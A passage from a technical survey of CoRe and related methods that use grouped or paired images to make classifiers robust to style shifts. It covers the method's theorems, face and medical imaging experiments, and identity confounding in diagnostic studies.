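$$\mathrm{Var}(f(X)) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\right]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y,\mathrm{ID}]\right)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

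A useful classifier needs the between-group variance, because it includes the difference in scores between sick and healthy patients. In the example, with the three groups weighted equally, the within-group variance is 0.33 and the between-group variance of the means 2, −2 and 0.5 is 2.72, so the ratio of within-group to between-group variance is 0.12.

If a ridge penalty halves all the weights of a linear model without an intercept, every logit halves too. The within-group and between-group variances both fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays at 0.12. The model is less confident but relies on style as much as before. CoRe could instead move the logits 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, which removes the within-group variance and leaves the between-group variance at 2.72.

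In practice the two effects are harder to separate, because a ridge penalty rarely shrinks all weights equally and a change that removes a style feature usually alters the group means too. But only CoRe's penalty distinguishes the two kinds of variance.

### Arbitrarily strong style shifts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two theorems about CoRe. Theorem 1 concerns the worst expected loss as the allowed style shift grows without limit. It applies to logistic regression with labels −1 and 1, and to images in which style acts linearly:

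$$X \leftarrow k_X(C) + WS$$

The core part k_X(C) can be any smooth function. The matrix W converts q style features into changes in the pixels. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Within every combination of label and ID, the style features have positive density around zero, so they vary in all q directions.
- W has full rank, so no style direction cancels out in the image.
- As the sample grows, the number of repeated observations is at least q with probability approaching 1. Repeated observations are the images beyond the first in each group, n − m in total.

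The pooled estimator then has infinite worst-case loss with probability 1. The worst-case loss of CoRe with an infinitely large λ converges to the lowest value any logistic regression of this form can achieve.

In the proof for CoRe, an infinite λ forces the predictions within each group to be equal. Two images in a group have the same core part, so they differ by W times the difference in their style features. Since their predictions are equal, the weight vector θ must be orthogonal to this difference between the images. With at least q repeated observations, the differences span every style direction, so θ is orthogonal to all of them and no style shift can change a prediction. CoRe then reduces to ordinary logistic regression under that constraint.

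Suppose an image has two pixels, X₁ = C + S and X₂ = S, where S is the style. Two photographs of one person share C and differ only in S, so both pixels change by the same amount, and the score θ₁X₁ + θ₂X₂ stays the same only if θ₁ + θ₂ = 0. The score is then θ₁(X₁ − X₂) = θ₁C, so CoRe removes the style without anyone having specified it. One group with two different photographs is enough to find this constraint, which then applies to everyone, including people who appear only once. A small fraction of grouped images can therefore be sufficient.

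The lowest achievable worst-case loss may still be high. If both pixels were C + S, no linear rule could separate the core from the style, so the same constraint would make the score zero for every image. CoRe would still satisfy the theorem, but its model would be useless for predicting the label.

The pooled estimator's infinite loss is also weaker evidence against pooling than it seems. In a finite sample, the style features are almost never exactly uncorrelated with the errors of the best style-free model, so pooling gives them some weight. Even if that weight is only 0.001, a large enough shift can make the loss arbitrarily high. We can't learn from Theorem 1 how badly pooling does under a shift of realistic size.

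### A distance on style shifts, and what it implies for small ones

To limit the size of a shift, we need a unit of measurement. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift against the variation already present within groups. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the style features given Y and ID. The cost of a shift Δ is

$$\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta.$$

If brightness has a within-group standard deviation of 20 units, a shift of 40 units counts as a distance of (40/20)² = 4. If rotation has a within-group standard deviation of 3 degrees, a shift of 6 degrees also counts as 4. The distance between two distributions of style is the smallest average distance needed to move one onto the other within each group, averaged over groups. The shifts to guard against are those with a distance of at most ξ, so ξ = 4 allows shifts of about two within-group standard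 deviations.

This choice makes the protection depend on how much each style feature varies within the training groups. If a feature hardly varies within groups, even a modest shift in it counts as very large and falls outside the set of shifts the method protects against. For example, repeated scans from one machine give no protection against a change of machine.

Theorem 2 covers any sufficiently smooth loss, and the image need not be linear in the style features. Let ζ be an upper bound on the within-group variance of style in any direction. Then

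$$\sup_{F:\,\text{cost}\le\xi} \mathbb{E}_F[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{F_0}[\ell] + \sqrt{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{F_0}\left[\mathrm{sd}(\ell \mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\right] + O(\max\{\xi,\zeta\}),$$

where F₀ is the training distribution and sd is the standard deviation. Apart from the remainder, the right-hand side is CoRe's objective with the standard deviation of the loss as its penalty and λ = √ξ. A larger anticipated shift calls for a larger penalty.

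Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.30 and an average within-group standard deviation of 0.08, while another has 0.32 and 0.02. With no shift, the first model is better. With ξ = 0.25, which means shifts of half a standard deviation, their approximate worst-case losses are 0.34 and 0.33, so the second is better.

The gradient of the loss with respect to style shows how fast the loss rises as style shifts in each direction. Among all shifts of strength ξ, the worst one raises the loss by √ξ times the standard deviation of the loss that style already causes within the group. The ordinary variation in the training data therefore indicates how much a small additional shift could raise the loss.

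The definition of the distance limits the average cost over groups, but the proof applies the limit ξ to each group separately. Under an average limit, the whole shift could fall on the groups where the loss varies most, so the penalty should be the square root of the average within-group variance. Take two equally common groups in which the loss has standard deviations of 0 and 2. The theorem's formula gives an increase of √ξ, while a shift concentrated on the second group gives 1.41√ξ. The theorem therefore holds as written only if ξ limits the cost in every group.

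The stated remainder is also too coarse. Since ζ limits the within-group variance, the penalty term is at most of order √(ξζ), which is never larger than max{ξ, ζ}, so the remainder could be as large as the penalty term. If the loss is smooth in the style features and those features have no heavy tails, a more careful expansion leaves a remainder of order ζ(ξ + √ξ). For ξ = 1 and ζ = 0.01, that is about 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for the penalty term. The approximation is therefore good when style varies little within groups and the shift is not many times larger than that variation.

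Neither theorem covers the case most users face, in which the penalty is finite, the shift is large and partners differ in more than style. Theorem 2 also assumes unlimited data and covers only one of the four penalties, while most of the paper's experiments use the variance of the logit.

### Related ways of using partners

CoRe's penalty can also improve data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images, such as rotated digits, and usually pools them with the originals. CoRe gives each copy the index of its original as its ID and penalizes the difference between the two.

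Suppose the training photographs of people with glasses tend to be of low quality, and we add low-quality copies of those photographs. Quality still predicts glasses in the pooled data, so training on that data doesn't discourage a model from relying on quality. CoRe's penalty does, because each copy differs from its original only in quality. In the paper's experiments, CoRe needed fewer augmented images than pooling did.

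*Vernier* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that answer questions about cause and effect. The training data contain pairs of questions with the same underlying structure but different wording, and a penalty discourages the model from assigning different probabilities to the possible answers across the two wordings. Training on both wordings without the penalty closed most of the performance gap between the wordings on familiar kinds of question, but only part of it on unfamiliar kinds.

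Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, groups each image with a copy that an attacker has altered to fool the model. It then penalizes the difference between their logits. With a squared penalty, this is CoRe's variance of the logit, since for a pair

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_1,f_2) = \frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}.$$

An attacker chooses each alteration to exploit the current model, whereas CoRe's theorems concern style features with a fixed distribution within groups. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report mixed empirical results for the defence and consider it an open question whether a penalty like CoRe's works against attacks.

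Grouped autoencoders use the same kind of data to try to separate content from style. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. In the version by Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, all images in a group share some of these numbers, which ideally capture the content, and each image has its own values for the rest, which ideally capture the style. CoRe skips the reconstruction and constrains only the classifier, so it doesn't have to account for every detail of the image. But it also doesn't produce separate descriptions of content and style that other tasks could use.

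Groups alone cannot split the content any further. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, gives the example of a small shape whose horizontal and vertical positions are content. A model could store the two positions or their sum and difference. Both versions contain the same information, and if the positions vary equally and independently between views, both fit the data equally well. Smith proposes designing augmentations whose strength differs between images and recording that strength. If the variance of one position grows as e^s with strength s, and that of the other as e^{2s}, the sum and difference become correlated whenever s is not zero, which rules them out as the independent factors. The ambiguity does not harm invariant prediction, because a classifier needs the content as a whole and can use either version.

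### When partners differ in more than style

Two real observations of the same object rarely differ only in domain. A tissue slide scanned on two machines is the ideal case, because the tissue is the same in both images. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, note that such images can still be far apart in a pathology model's feature space, and that several earlier methods train on aligned scans like these. Two photographs of a person taken years apart are a less ideal pair, because the face itself has changed.

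In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) study how such imperfections affect learning. They call two inputs an invariant pair if the inputs are meant to differ only in ways that a prediction should ignore. They train a linear predictor on features from a fixed pretrained network. They assume that the distribution of the label given the stable features is the same across domains, whereas in CoRe's graph the distribution of the core features given the label stays the same.

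In their model, the difference between two partners is a pure style difference plus random noise of variance σ² in every direction, including the core ones. They analyse a penalty on the squared difference between partners' scores, which for pairs is CoRe's penalty up to a constant. Their bound on the loss in a new domain contains two terms that pull λ in opposite directions:

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{8\lambda\,(g+\sigma^2)}$$

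Here w\* is the best predictor that uses only stable features, ρ limits the size of the shift, and g is the strength of the style variation in the direction where the pairs show it least. The first term comes from noise. Paired observations also differ slightly in their core features, so the penalty acts on w\* too, and this term grows with λ. The second term is the remaining sensitivity to style, which a larger λ reduces.

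Without noise, only the second term remains, and it vanishes as λ grows, which agrees with CoRe's Theorem 1. With σ² = 0.01 and every other quantity set to 1, the sum is smallest near λ = 5, at about 0.05, and rises to about 0.50 at λ = 100. So, at least according to this bound, a very large penalty is a bad choice even when the noise variance is only 1% of the style variation. More pairs reduce a separate sampling term but not these two.

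Geometric Robustness Invariant Training (GRIT), the method that Bai and colleagues propose instead, removes style directions from the features before training:

1. Compute the difference between the features of the two partners in every pair.
2. Find the directions in which these differences are largest, using the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix.
3. Remove the first r of these directions from all features.
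4. Train any predictor on what remains.

The penalty affects every direction in proportion to how much partners differ along it, whereas GRIT either removes a direction completely or leaves it unchanged. If the mean squared differences are 4 in one direction and 1 in another, GRIT with r = 1 removes the first and keeps the second. It would do the same if they were 9 and 1, but the penalty on the first direction would more than double. Small noise in core directions therefore has little effect on GRIT, as long as style differences dominate. With the right r and enough pairs, the part of GRIT's error bound due to noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of pairs, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves it.

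Choosing r is a new difficulty. If r is too small, some style directions remain, and a large enough shift along them can ruin a predictor that uses them. If r is too large, GRIT removes useful features. The ordering can also fail when partners differ more in some core direction than in the weakest style direction, because GRIT then removes the core direction before the style direction.

Bai and colleagues compared ERM alone with ERM plus either the penalty or GRIT, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. UrbanCars has two style features, the background and an object next to the car. The table gives test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets, in per cent.

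| Dataset and pairs | ERM | ERM with penalty | ERM with GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, 256 pairs | 17.0 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| Waterbirds, 240 pairs | 52.7 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| UrbanCars, 256 pairs with different backgrounds | 20.4 | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| UrbanCars, 256 pairs with different objects | 20.4 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| UrbanCars, 128 pairs of each kind | 20.4 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

The UrbanCars rows show that the variety of the pairs can matter more than their number. Pairs with different backgrounds teach the model to ignore the background, but it can still rely on the co-occurring object. Splitting the same number of pairs between those that vary the background and those that vary the co-occurring object raised GRIT's worst-group accuracy by at least 15 points.

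On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 79.8% with the same features and full group labels. The 240 pairs closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO. But Bai and colleagues tuned all methods on validation data with group labels or held-out colour environments, so the pairs replaced that information only in training.

GRIT's advantage over the penalty also depends on the number of pairs. On a version of MNIST with two artificial colour cues and noisy pairs, the two methods were comparable when pairs were scarce. With 4,096 pairs, GRIT reached 80.0% and the penalty 71.4%.

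### Making partners that the data do not contain

In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) create pairs on purpose, for example by recolouring a digit or pasting a bird onto another background. They also train the whole network instead of using fixed features.

Surner and colleagues penalize the distance between the feature contributions of paired images. A feature's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. If two features contribute 2 and −1 for one image and −1 and 2 for its partner, the score is 1 for both images. CoRe's logit penalty would be zero, but theirs would not, because the model reached the two scores in different ways. A second term in their method keeps images of different classes apart, so that the network cannot satisfy the penalty by treating all images alike.

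Each training step makes two updates to the network. The first brings the partners' contributions closer together, and the second is an ordinary update on the labelled data. If the share of pairs whose partners receive different class predictions reaches a threshold, the method shrinks the second update so that the first dominates.

On ColoredMNIST, this gave 72.8% test accuracy, almost equal to the 73.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits. Waterbirds-100 is a more telling test because every waterbird in its training set is on water and every landbird is on land, so methods that give more weight to unusual examples have none to use. Surner and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 37.9% to 86.3% with 124 pairs made by swapping backgrounds, which supplied the missing combinations of bird and background. Making these pairs required much more than an ID, because someone had to know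 that the background was the style feature and cut out the birds.

The CelebA hair-colour task, which uses photographs of faces, was harder. Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's gender while keeping the hair colour. The edits often left visible artefacts and changed the hair as well, because gender and hairstyle are closely linked in photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points over ten runs. A method that uses no pairs and gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified reached 81.1%, and GroupDRO with group labels reached 88.9%. The best threshold allowed about 50% disagreement, compared with 10% on the other datasets, because requiring flawed pairs to agree closely interfered with learning the hair features the task depends on.

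## How well has grouping by identity worked in experiments?

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen found that CoRe made far fewer errors than the pooled estimator when a style feature changed at test time, but usually made somewhat more errors when nothing changed. They compared it only with the pooled estimator because the other methods they considered need domain labels. Both estimators use the same network, usually a small one with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Most of the experiments use CelebA, which records who is in each photograph. The error rates are averages over five training runs on the same data, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but not the effect of which training images were chosen.

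### Ten people per training set

One experiment, in which the task is to detect whether a person wears glasses, has no deliberate shift. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took the 50 people with the most photographs in the CelebA training data and divided them into five training sets, each with ten people and 287 to 296 photographs. With so few people, a chance pattern can look predictive, for example if the glasses wearers happen to stand in front of darker backgrounds. CoRe grouped the photographs by person and label. The test set had 2,578 photographs of other people.

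| Training set | Pooled, test error (%) | CoRe, test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.08 | 15.08 |
| 2 | 23.81 | 17.00 |
| 3 | 18.61 | 14.79 |
| 4 | 25.97 | 21.12 |
| 5 | 23.64 | 21.49 |

CoRe reduced the error on all five sets, by 9% to 29% in relative terms. Both estimators classified every training photograph correctly, so the penalty selected a better rule from the many that fit the training data perfectly.

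On test photographs, the average within-group variance of the logit for the first training set was 18.86 with pooling and 0.70 with CoRe. Smaller logits overall could explain part of that drop, but the ratio of within-group to between-group variance also fell as the CoRe penalty grew, and a stronger ridge penalty did not lower it. The four versions of CoRe's penalty had test errors between 15.08% and 15.59%, too close to distinguish statistically.

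These results are evidence that grouping helps when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence that it helps when the domain changes, because chance patterns fade as the training set grows, but a real link between hospital and diagnosis does not.

### Reversing who wears glasses

To test CoRe on a lasting bias, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen used gender classification. In the 16,982 training images, most men wear glasses and most women do not. An unshifted test set of 4,224 images has the same pattern, but in a shifted test set of 1,120 images, every woman wears glasses and no man does. The training data contain only 500 repeated observations, meaning images beyond the first in their group. CoRe can learn to ignore glasses only from people photographed both with and without them.

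When men and women each made up half of the repeated observations, CoRe lowered the error on the shifted test, where the link between glasses and gender is reversed, from 38.54% to 24.07%. It raised the error on the unshifted test, where glasses help to predict gender, from 2.00% to 5.85%. At these error rates, CoRe lowers the average error if more than about 21% of future images come from the shifted distribution.

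Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then increased the share of men among the repeated observations without changing the size of the training set or its overall balance of men and women. The table gives error in per cent.

| Men among repeated observations | Pooled, unshifted | CoRe, unshifted | Pooled, shifted | CoRe, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 5.85 | 38.54 | 24.07 |
| 75% | 1.98 | 6.99 | 43.41 | 27.05 |
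| 90% | 2.00 | 7.74 | 47.64 | 30.63 |
| 95% | 1.89 | 9.35 | 48.96 | 29.57 |
| 99% | 1.70 | 10.51 | 50.11 | 32.91 |
| 100% | 1.93 | 10.11 | 49.41 | 35.68 |

Unbalanced groups made CoRe worse on both tests. When the repeated observations included only men, about 37% of images had to be reversed for CoRe to match the baseline, up from 21%.

The pooled estimator ignores the groups, but it also got worse on the shifted test. The training images must therefore have changed, probably because fewer of them showed women with glasses. The relative gain is therefore a fairer measure of what the groups contribute. It stayed between 34% and 40% as long as some of the repeated observations showed women, and fell to 28% when none did.

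Half of the shifted test images show men without glasses, and the whole gain in the last row could come from them. The row therefore doesn't establish that a network can learn from men alone to ignore glasses on women.

### Variance penalties that ignore identity

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested whether penalizing variance would help without grouping by identity. They tried two penalties, one on the variance of the logit among all images with the same label and one on its variance over all images. Neither improved on the pooled estimator in the shifted test.

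Grouping by label probably fails because nearly all the men in the training data wear glasses and nearly all the women do not. A classifier that uses only glasses therefore gives almost the same score to everyone with the same label. The penalty on within-label variance is already close to zero for this classifier, so it does nothing to discourage the shortcut. Penalizing all variance, like a ridge penalty, also shrinks the difference in scores between men and women.

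### Photographs of one person or copies of one photograph

In another experiment on detecting glasses, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen linked the label to image quality. They applied extra compression, in varying amounts, to the training photographs of people with glasses and left the others unchanged. People can barely see the difference. In the shifted test set, the photographs of people without glasses were compressed instead.

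In an experiment with 20,000 training images and 5,000 repeated observations, CoRe grouped photographs of the same person wearing glasses and left photographs without glasses ungrouped. The pooled estimator's error was 2% on the unshifted test set and 65% on the shifted one, which is worse than guessing. CoRe's error was 13% on the unshifted set and 28% on the shifted one.

The next experiment used copies of a single photograph at two compression levels instead of different photographs of the same person. CoRe's error on the shifted test set fell from 28% to 13%. The copies preserved the link between image quality and label, and they did not noticeably improve the pooled estimator.

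The copies do better because they differ only in compression, so removing the difference between their logits only stops the classifier from relying on compression. Two photographs of one person also differ in other ways, so compression accounts for only part of the difference in their logits. The glasses may look different, or hair may partly cover them, in which case the penalty also discourages the network from using the evidence it needs. Bai and colleagues model this problem as noise in the core features.

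A related experiment brightened photographs of people wearing glasses, as if they had worn sunglasses outdoors, and compared three ways of forming groups. Grouping copies of one photograph at different brightness levels worked best, followed by grouping different photographs of one person. Grouping different people with the same label gave CoRe a much smaller advantage over pooling.

In the compression experiment, making the copies requires knowing that compression is the problem. Grouping photographs of the same person requires no such knowledge, so its 28% error rate is a better guide to how well CoRe can handle a style feature that nobody has identified.

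### How many pairs are enough

The most striking result comes from artificial images of stick figures, where the task is to tell children from adults and height is the core feature. In training, children move a lot and adults stand nearly still, but in the shifted test adults also make large movements. CoRe cut the error on the shifted test from 41% to 9% using 20,000 images, including 50 repeated observations that each showed a figure from another image in a slightly different posture.

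Two other experiments add altered copies of images to the training data. In the first, the task is to distinguish elephants from horses. The training data includes 250 greyscale copies of elephant photographs, and the shifted test has greyscale horses and reddish-brown elephants. In the second, the task is to recognize handwritten digits. The training data has 10,000 upright originals and 200 rotated copies, and the test digits are all rotated. The table gives error in per cent.

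| Task | Training images | Repeated observations | Pooled, unshifted | CoRe, unshifted | Pooled, shifted | CoRe, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick figures | 20,000 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 9 |
| Elephants and horses | 1,850 | 250 | 24 | 30 | 53 | 30 |
| Rotated digits | 10,200 | 200 | – | – | 22 | 10 |

CoRe's results on the stick figures varied widely from run to run with only 20 repeated observations, but were about as good with 50 as with 500 or 2,000. This fits the theory, which requires at least as many repeated observations as there are style directions. A stick figure's movement consists of a few angles between its body, arms and legs. Photographs of faces vary in many more ways, so 50 repeated observations may not be enough for them.

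The elephants were already nearly grey, so their greyscale copies hardly differed from the originals. CoRe still learned to ignore colour, with the same error of about 30% on both tests. When paired images differ only in style, even a small difference is enough for the model to learn what to ignore, provided the penalty is strong. CoRe lost six points of accuracy on the unshifted test as a result.

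Surner and colleagues, who train on purpose-made pairs, also found that a few pairs work nearly as well as many when the style feature is easy to isolate. On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. On the CelebA hair-colour task, where the edited partners also differ in other ways, the same increase in pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 67.5% to 74.7%.

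### Small networks and chosen shifts

Apart from the experiment with ten people per training set, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen created every shift themselves. They chose one style feature, linked it to the label and then reversed or removed the link, which gives CoRe a large error to correct. Real hospitals differ in several style features at once, and the link between style and label usually weakens rather than reverses. The networks were small even for the time, and the face images measured only 64 by 48 pixels.

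In the one check with a stronger model, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen repeated the gender experiment with features from Inception V3, a large network already trained on a broad collection of photographs. They kept the features fixed and trained only a logistic regression on them. CoRe lowered the error on the shifted test from 30.29% to 21.70% and raised it on the unshifted test from 5.53% to 5.85%. The better features did not remove the bias, but correcting it added much less error on the unshifted test than in the original experiment. Because the features stayed fixed, the experiment does not show what happens when CoRe retrains a whole pretrained network.

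### Later tests of the penalty

Few independent studies have tested grouping by identity. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggested grouping medical images by patient and recordings by speaker, but tested neither. Later studies mostly use altered copies or additional labels instead. For example, *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) pairs images of the same object across known domains.

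*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) contains the most direct later test of CoRe's penalty. It pairs each image with an altered copy and examines whether penalizing differences in their logits improves on adding the copies to the training data. The experiments cover five benchmarks with larger networks, using CLIP models pretrained on images and captions for three of them.

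The table shows results for copies designed to vary a known style feature, for example by pasting an animal onto a different background. Scores are percent accuracy on new domains, except for iWildCam, which uses F1 averaged over species. F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms.

| Benchmark | Adding the copies | CoRe's logit penalty | Logit attribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
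| ImageNet-9 (objects on new backgrounds) | 86.0 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in new contexts) | 95.9 | 95.3 | 96.5 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 84.5 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 36.5 | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue from several hospitals) | 90.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Average | 78.7 | 78.6 | 81.1 |

On average, CoRe's penalty did not improve results. The result was similar with randomly altered copies, at 76.2 with the penalty and 76.6 without it. Ordinary training without any copies averaged 71.4, so the copies themselves helped.

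This result differs from the compression experiment, in which adding copies did nothing and penalizing their differences helped a great deal. The copies in that experiment kept the link between style and label. Pasting an animal onto another background breaks that link, so training on the pooled data already discourages the network from relying on the background, and the penalty helps less.

The paper also identifies a weakness of the penalty when there are many classes. Replacing the background may remove a second animal in it. CoRe's penalty pushes every class's logit to be the same for the original image and its copy, including the logit for the missing animal, so it trains the network to ignore that animal. To test this explanation, the researchers pasted a small extra animal into every iWildCam image. The score was then 28.2 with the copies alone and 23.9 with the penalty.

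Logit attribution matching avoids this by comparing only how much each feature contributes to the score of the labelled class. It scored 29.8 on the altered iWildCam images, and on all five benchmarks it did better than adding the copies. When the researchers fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on the original iWildCam data, it raised the score from 47.1 to 48.7.

CoRe's penalty helped with both kinds of copies on Camelyon17, which has only two classes, tumour and no tumour. Almost all of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's tasks also had two classes, so their results may be too optimistic for larger label sets. Real photographs of one object could cause the same problem when other objects appear in only some of them.

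### The same tissue on several scanners

In medicine, the closest test to grouping by patient uses repeated scans of the same tissue. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) collected 323 lung cancer specimens and scanned each on six devices and once more at a lower magnification. The task was to predict from a slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene.

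The ScanGen loss was used to train a small network on top of each of five frozen pathology foundation models. It pulls together representations of the same specimen from different scanners and pushes apart representations of different specimens from the same scanner. It compares representations rather than logits, and the second comparison requires knowing which scanner made each image, so ScanGen does not fully remove the need for a domain label. Training with ScanGen used 54 specimens, and the mutation labels for the main task came from 1,144 slides in public collections.

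Carloni and colleagues measured how much the logits for each of 224 other specimens varied between scanners. They measured this variation relative to the logits' average size, so a model could not improve its result just by shrinking all its logits. ScanGen reduced the variation for all five models, by 8% to 69%. The AUC for predicting the mutation also rose for all five, by 0.011 to 0.034.

The result is valuable because these differences come from real machines, unlike the shifts in the CoRe experiments. However, the gains in AUC are small for a test set of this size. The comparison models also did not train on the 54 specimens, so some of the improvement could come from seeing images from these scanners rather than from knowing which images show the same tissue. The foundation models stayed fixed, which Filiot and colleagues describe as typical of methods that use aligned scans. *SCORPION*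 (2025) penalizes differences between a tissue image and a copy with an altered style, which avoids repeated scanning but requires the altered style to imitate scanner effects well.

All six scanners in the main test also appeared in training, so Carloni and colleagues tried training on fewer of them. With only three types of scanner, ScanGen still reduced disagreement across all six by 27%. The best training combinations always included a Hamamatsu device and the Leica GT450, while the worst most often paired the GT450 with another Leica model, the AT2. A network learns little about scanners from two scans of the same tissue if the machines produce similar images.

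## What goes wrong when the grouping variable is itself confounded?

CoRe treats any difference between two images of the same person with the same label as style. This goes wrong when something besides the person's identity shapes the groups, such as the hospital, the course of a disease or the reason for taking a second image.

### Each patient goes to one hospital

Many patients have all their scans at the hospital nearest to them. Identity then determines the domain, and the domain determines the style intervention:

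```
ID ─────► D ─────► Δ ─────► S
```

Δ is therefore the same in every image of a group. For example, a hospital's metal token looks the same in all of a patient's images, so the penalty does not reduce a model's reliance on it.

CoRe allows style to depend on identity. One person's photographs can be darker on average than another's, and the method still works if brightness also varies enough among each person's photographs. If a style direction does not vary within groups, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen expect it not to vary in the future either. That expectation fails when the model is used at a new hospital.

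A small example, derived here from CoRe's definitions and not taken from the paper, shows how much protection is lost. Let the score depend on one core and one style feature, with C constant within groups, and let τ² be the within-group variance of S:

$$f = w_c C + w_s S, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda\, w_s^2 \tau^2$$

A style shift Δ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of Δ²/τ², so a bound of ξ allows shifts of size up to √ξ τ. With ξ = 4, the limit is 2 units when τ = 1 and 0.2 units when τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, covering a 2-unit shift at a new hospital would require ξ = 400.

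Let Y have variance 1, and let C and S each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. With squared-error loss and no penalty, both features get a fitted weight of 0.33. With λ = 10, CoRe lowers the style weight to 0.04 and raises the core weight to 0.48 when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, the style weight is 0.31 and the core weight is 0.34, almost the same as without a penalty. The two cases have the same distribution of Y, C and S over all images and differ only in the share of the style variation that occurs within groups.

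Making λ a hundred times larger would make up for the smaller τ, as long as C is constant within groups. When τ is exactly zero, no value of λ helps. If the style feature in the earlier two-feature example were also constant within each pair, the two opposite processes would again produce identical data.

### Hospital effects in chest X-rays

The pneumonia study shows how strong a cue of this kind can be. The model trained jointly on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Models trained at a single hospital did about as well as the joint model on their own hospital's test images, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Knowing the hospital does not help to rank patients within it, so the much higher pooled AUC largely reflects the difference between hospitals. It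 cannot come from recognizing patients, because Zech and colleagues kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split between training and test data.

Covering up the token would not have removed the cue. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were individually enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The differences probably include image processing and compression, which affect the whole image.

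Later studies found similar gaps. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues report that COVID-19 models were accurate on X-rays from sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from new ones. They point to differences in machines and patient positioning. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a comparison of network architectures across four large chest X-ray collections. No architecture was consistently robust, which suggests that the data matter more than the architecture.

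Source and diagnosis are even more tightly linked in public brain MRI data. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) point out in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* that each dataset mostly covers one disease, cohort and age range. Pooling such datasets and grouping by patient would leave the source constant in nearly every group.

### Recognizing the person instead of the disease

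All images in an ID group show the same person, so CoRe does not penalize a model for recognizing people. If each person has only one label, a model that memorizes who is sick fits the training data perfectly and gives all of a person's images the same score, but it learns nothing that applies to anyone else.

Evaluation can hide this problem. In studies with many recordings per person, a record-wise split assigns each recording to training or test at random, so most people appear in both, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings together. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) uses the term identity confounding for when a classifier learns to recognize people instead of their disease. It cites a review by Saeb and colleagues, which found that 28 of 62 diagnostic studies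 with repeated measurements had used record-wise splits.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed a test for identity confounding:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's recordings get the same new label.
2. Split the recordings record-wise, then train and test a classifier on the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat many times and look at the distribution of the AUC.

Shuffling the diagnoses breaks the link between the data and the disease, so a classifier that could not recognize people would have an AUC of about 0.5. In smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution, so there was little or no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's. For a tapping task, also with 22 people, the true AUC lay in the tail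 of the distribution, which indicates that the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as how to recognize people. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people grew, because telling 240 people apart is harder than telling 22 apart.

Other kinds of recording show the same effect. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on movement data with a record-wise split identified individual children with 100% accuracy. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, examined recordings of brain activity from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression. Splitting the recordings into two-second segments at random gave an AUC of 0.9996 for depression, compared with 0.939 when they split by person. They then trained a classifier to identify the person, without access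 to any diagnosis, and looked up the diagnosis of whoever it identified, which gave an AUC of 1.000.

In that study, the standard deviation across repeats was 0.0004 with the segment-level split and 0.045 with the subject-wise split, so the misleading evaluation also looked far more precise. The subject-wise AUC was still high, which suggests that the recordings also contain a real signal of depression.

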